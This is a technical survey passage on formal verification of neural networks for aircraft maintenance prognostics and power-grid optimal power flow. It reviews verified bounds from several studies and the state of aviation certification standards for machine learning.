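In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, or ForMuLA. The project examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. The estimates would help ground staff decide when to service a bearing, instead of following a fixed schedule.

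The network takes readings from several sensors over a period of time and returns one number. No table defines the correct life for every set of readings, so the requirements mostly describe how the estimate should respond to changes. Collins also supplied three such networks to the verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues list the properties for them:

| Property | Inputs covered | Requirement |
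|---|---|---|
| Robustness (or stability) | 2 to 16 input values change by 5 to 40% | The estimate changes only by a permitted amount |
| Monotonicity | Inputs shift in one direction by 5 to 20% | The estimate moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Inputs lie in given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

Monotonicity means that if the network estimates 120 hours of remaining life, it should not estimate more when the readings shift towards greater wear and nothing else changes. The requirement is sensible, but a network that always gives the same estimate would pass both this test and the stability test. Only the if-then properties limit the estimate itself, and how informative they are depends on the ranges the engineers choose.

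In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) describe a convolutional network and write its stability and monotonicity requirements as formal properties that should hold for all valid readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) reduce these requirements to local properties around the points of a test dataset, which existing verifiers can handle. They combine abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for a counterexample.

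The method worked on the bearing network, but it gives no guarantee for readings between the checked neighbourhoods. Kirov and colleagues left bounding the resulting error to future work. The grid argument for the sine network would need an enormous number of points for the bearing network, because each input contains many sensor readings. Even the largest robustness property in the competition allows only 16 of these readings to vary.

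EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to scale to networks with many inputs. According to Cofer, formal evidence might support even the most critical functions if the network has only a few numerical inputs with known limits, but complex networks, such as those for images, could not yet meet the assurance objectives.

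*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) described formal verifiers as slow, limited to small ReLU networks and unable to handle real aerospace models, and it preferred black-box testing. The claim about size is now too broad because the 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters, although some of its questions involved changing only a single pixel.

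### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest way to run a grid's generators while meeting demand and respecting equipment limits. Operators have to solve it repeatedly as demand changes. The full AC version uses nonlinear equations, and its best solution is difficult to find. The DC version replaces these equations with linear approximations.

#### Proofs for the DC version

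In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict optimal power flow solutions from the demand. They used mixed-integer programming to find the largest possible violation of the generator and line limits. The violations could be substantial, and the test data gave only a lower bound on the largest one.

They also calculated the largest distance between the network's answer and the optimal one, and the largest excess cost. These bounds go beyond stability by limiting the network's error against a reference. The calculation is possible because the optimum of the DC problem satisfies known conditions, which the solver can include alongside the network.

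*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) added a penalty for violations to the training loss. This reduced the worst violation of generation limits by at least 25 per cent. But the networks could still be far from optimal:

| Grid | Worst distance from the optimum (%) | Worst excess cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 72 | 6 |
| 118 buses | 382 | 9 |
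| 162 buses | 838 | 45 |

A *bus* is a node of the grid, such as a substation. The figures are for networks trained with a squared penalty. The first column can be much larger than the second because an answer can use quite different generators from the optimum and still cost little more.

#### Larger grids and the AC version

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied formal verification to two neural network designs for AC grids with 57 to 793 buses. A *power network* predicts the generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. A *voltage network* predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the currents and power flows.

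The conventional solver repeats its calculation until the answer converges, so a verifier cannot easily bound the result. Giraud and colleagues could therefore verify only the generator settings for the power network, but for the voltage network they could also bound line flows and the voltages at all buses. The voltage network ran at 6,780 to 60,397 times the speed of the full optimization, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

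The researchers trained each design in two ways. Ordinary training penalized violations on sampled demands, and the second method also penalized CROWN's upper limit on the worst violation for any demand. CROWN needs linear bounds, so the researchers had to replace some of the formulas during training. For example, they replaced the formula for the size of a voltage with components a and b, √(a² + b²), with an upper bound that adds 0.414 times the smaller component to the larger, ignoring signs. For components of 3 and 4, this gives about 5.24 instead of 5, and the error is never more than about 8 per cent.

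After training, they used α,β-CROWN to find the smallest upper limit on the violation that it could prove. The verifier checks only whether a given limit holds, so they searched by repeated halving. Suppose the violation is known to be at most 8. The program first tests a limit of 4. If the verifier proves it, the program tests 2. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the program tests a limit larger than 4. The last limit proved is valid wherever the search stops, but it may be far above the true worst case.

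The table shows the results for generators' active power in the voltage network. The values are in "per unit", a standard scale for the grid. If one unit is 100 MW, as is common, 4.66 units are 466 MW.

| Grid | Ordinary training: largest violation in tests | Ordinary training: proven limit | Worst-case training: largest violation in tests | Worst-case training: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
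| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

For the 793-bus grid, the true worst violation after the new training lies between 0.76 and 4.66. The proven limit fell from 3,820, a factor of about 800, but the largest violation among 5,000 test cases barely changed. Giraud and colleagues take the tighter limits as a sign that the network has learned the grid's feasible operating points more precisely. The test results give little support for this, and much of the improvement may come from the network being easier to bound. The earlier limit certainly reflected a weak proof more than a realistic forecast. The verifier had only 300 seconds to compute each limit on the two larger grids, and 100 seconds on the smaller ones.

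Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first verification of all operational constraints for large AC networks. "Verification" here means proving an upper limit on each kind of violation, and that limit is usually above zero. For the voltage network on the 57-bus grid, however, the proof rules out any line overload. On the 793-bus grid, the proven limit allows voltages up to 0.35 units outside their permitted range. Grids normally keep voltages within about 0.1 units of the nominal value, so this limit is too loose for an operator to rely on.

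The proofs also leave out the important requirement that the power arriving at a bus with no generator must equal the demand there. The voltage network satisfies this only approximately. The new training improved the worst-case limits but worsened this balance. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual buses fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power, and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power, which supports the voltage but delivers no net energy.

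The competition has a related benchmark that includes power balance, but Ladner and colleagues explain that it checks only small changes around a demand with a known feasible solution. Giraud and colleagues covered every demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value at each bus. This much larger set includes combinations that may never occur, such as minimum demand at one bus and maximum demand at all its neighbours. Restricting the range reduced nearly all of the power network's violations to almost zero. The voltage network's limits remained large because its nonlinear formulas kept the bounds loose.

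Some power lines also amplify errors. In one example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 units becomes a current error of about 50 units. Rounding a voltage near 1 to single precision would add only about 0.0003 units to that current, so on these grids the neural network's error matters far more than rounding its output.

An operator can limit the damage from a bad prediction. Generators accept direct commands, so software can lower any setting that exceeds its limit, although other generators then have to make up the difference. With a voltage network, the operator can also calculate the flows for each answer and reject any answer that would overload a line. Neither check shows how close the answer is to the cheapest one. For the AC networks, Giraud and colleagues measured that closeness only on test cases, where the answers scored between 95.8 and 99.9 per cent on cost optimality.

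### What aviation regulators accept

EASA has set out its expectations in a series of concept papers. As Christensen and colleagues summarize them, testing alone is not enough, and an applicant must state how well the network generalizes beyond its training data, verify it against its requirements, and show that it is stable and robust throughout its intended domain.

Formal methods are one way to provide this evidence. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), who work on networks for predictive maintenance, cite EASA's guidance as advocating these methods during training and when verifying the final model. But ForMuLA deliberately recommends no particular method or tool. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a follow-up research project, notes that in several areas covered by the concept papers, further research is needed to find practicable ways to comply. A supplier can therefore find out what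 to demonstrate, but not which certificate will be sufficient.

The industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is meant to fill in more of the detail. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are developing it jointly. In August 2025, they gave June 2026 as the target for publication (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in August 2026, using its earlier name, AS6983. EUROCAE lists the supporting information as a draft due in June 2027.

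Cofer's outline of the 2023 draft separates the trained model from the program that runs on the aircraft. The developer first shows that the model generalizes and is stable and robust, then that the implementation preserves these properties on the target hardware. A proof about the real-arithmetic network would support the first step, but the second needs evidence about rounding and the order of operations. In the draft's own vocabulary, "stability" concerns small changes around training points and "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the intended domain.

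Developers need more evidence when the consequences of failure are more serious. Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that some machine-learning systems, including one that recognizes runway signs, are compatible with conventional processes up to level C. Higher levels need methods designed for machine learning. For level D, Cofer proposed treating the network as a black box, testing it against its requirements, and adding some documentation of its data and design.

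Maintenance software follows a separate approval route. According to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), the operator's authority validates algorithms that run on the ground, and airlines can rely on them only for tasks that do not affect safety. Guidance on assuring the algorithms themselves is still in preparation. The bearing network in ForMuLA was intended for this kind of ground use, so even a successful proof would not have shown that a regulator accepts such evidence for a safety-critical function.

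None of the three applications is an approved product that relies on a neural-network certificate. ForMuLA was a study, HCAS and VCAS are proof-of-concept systems, and Giraud and colleagues used benchmark grids. Such a product may have been approved elsewhere, but a supplier cannot cite these projects as precedent.
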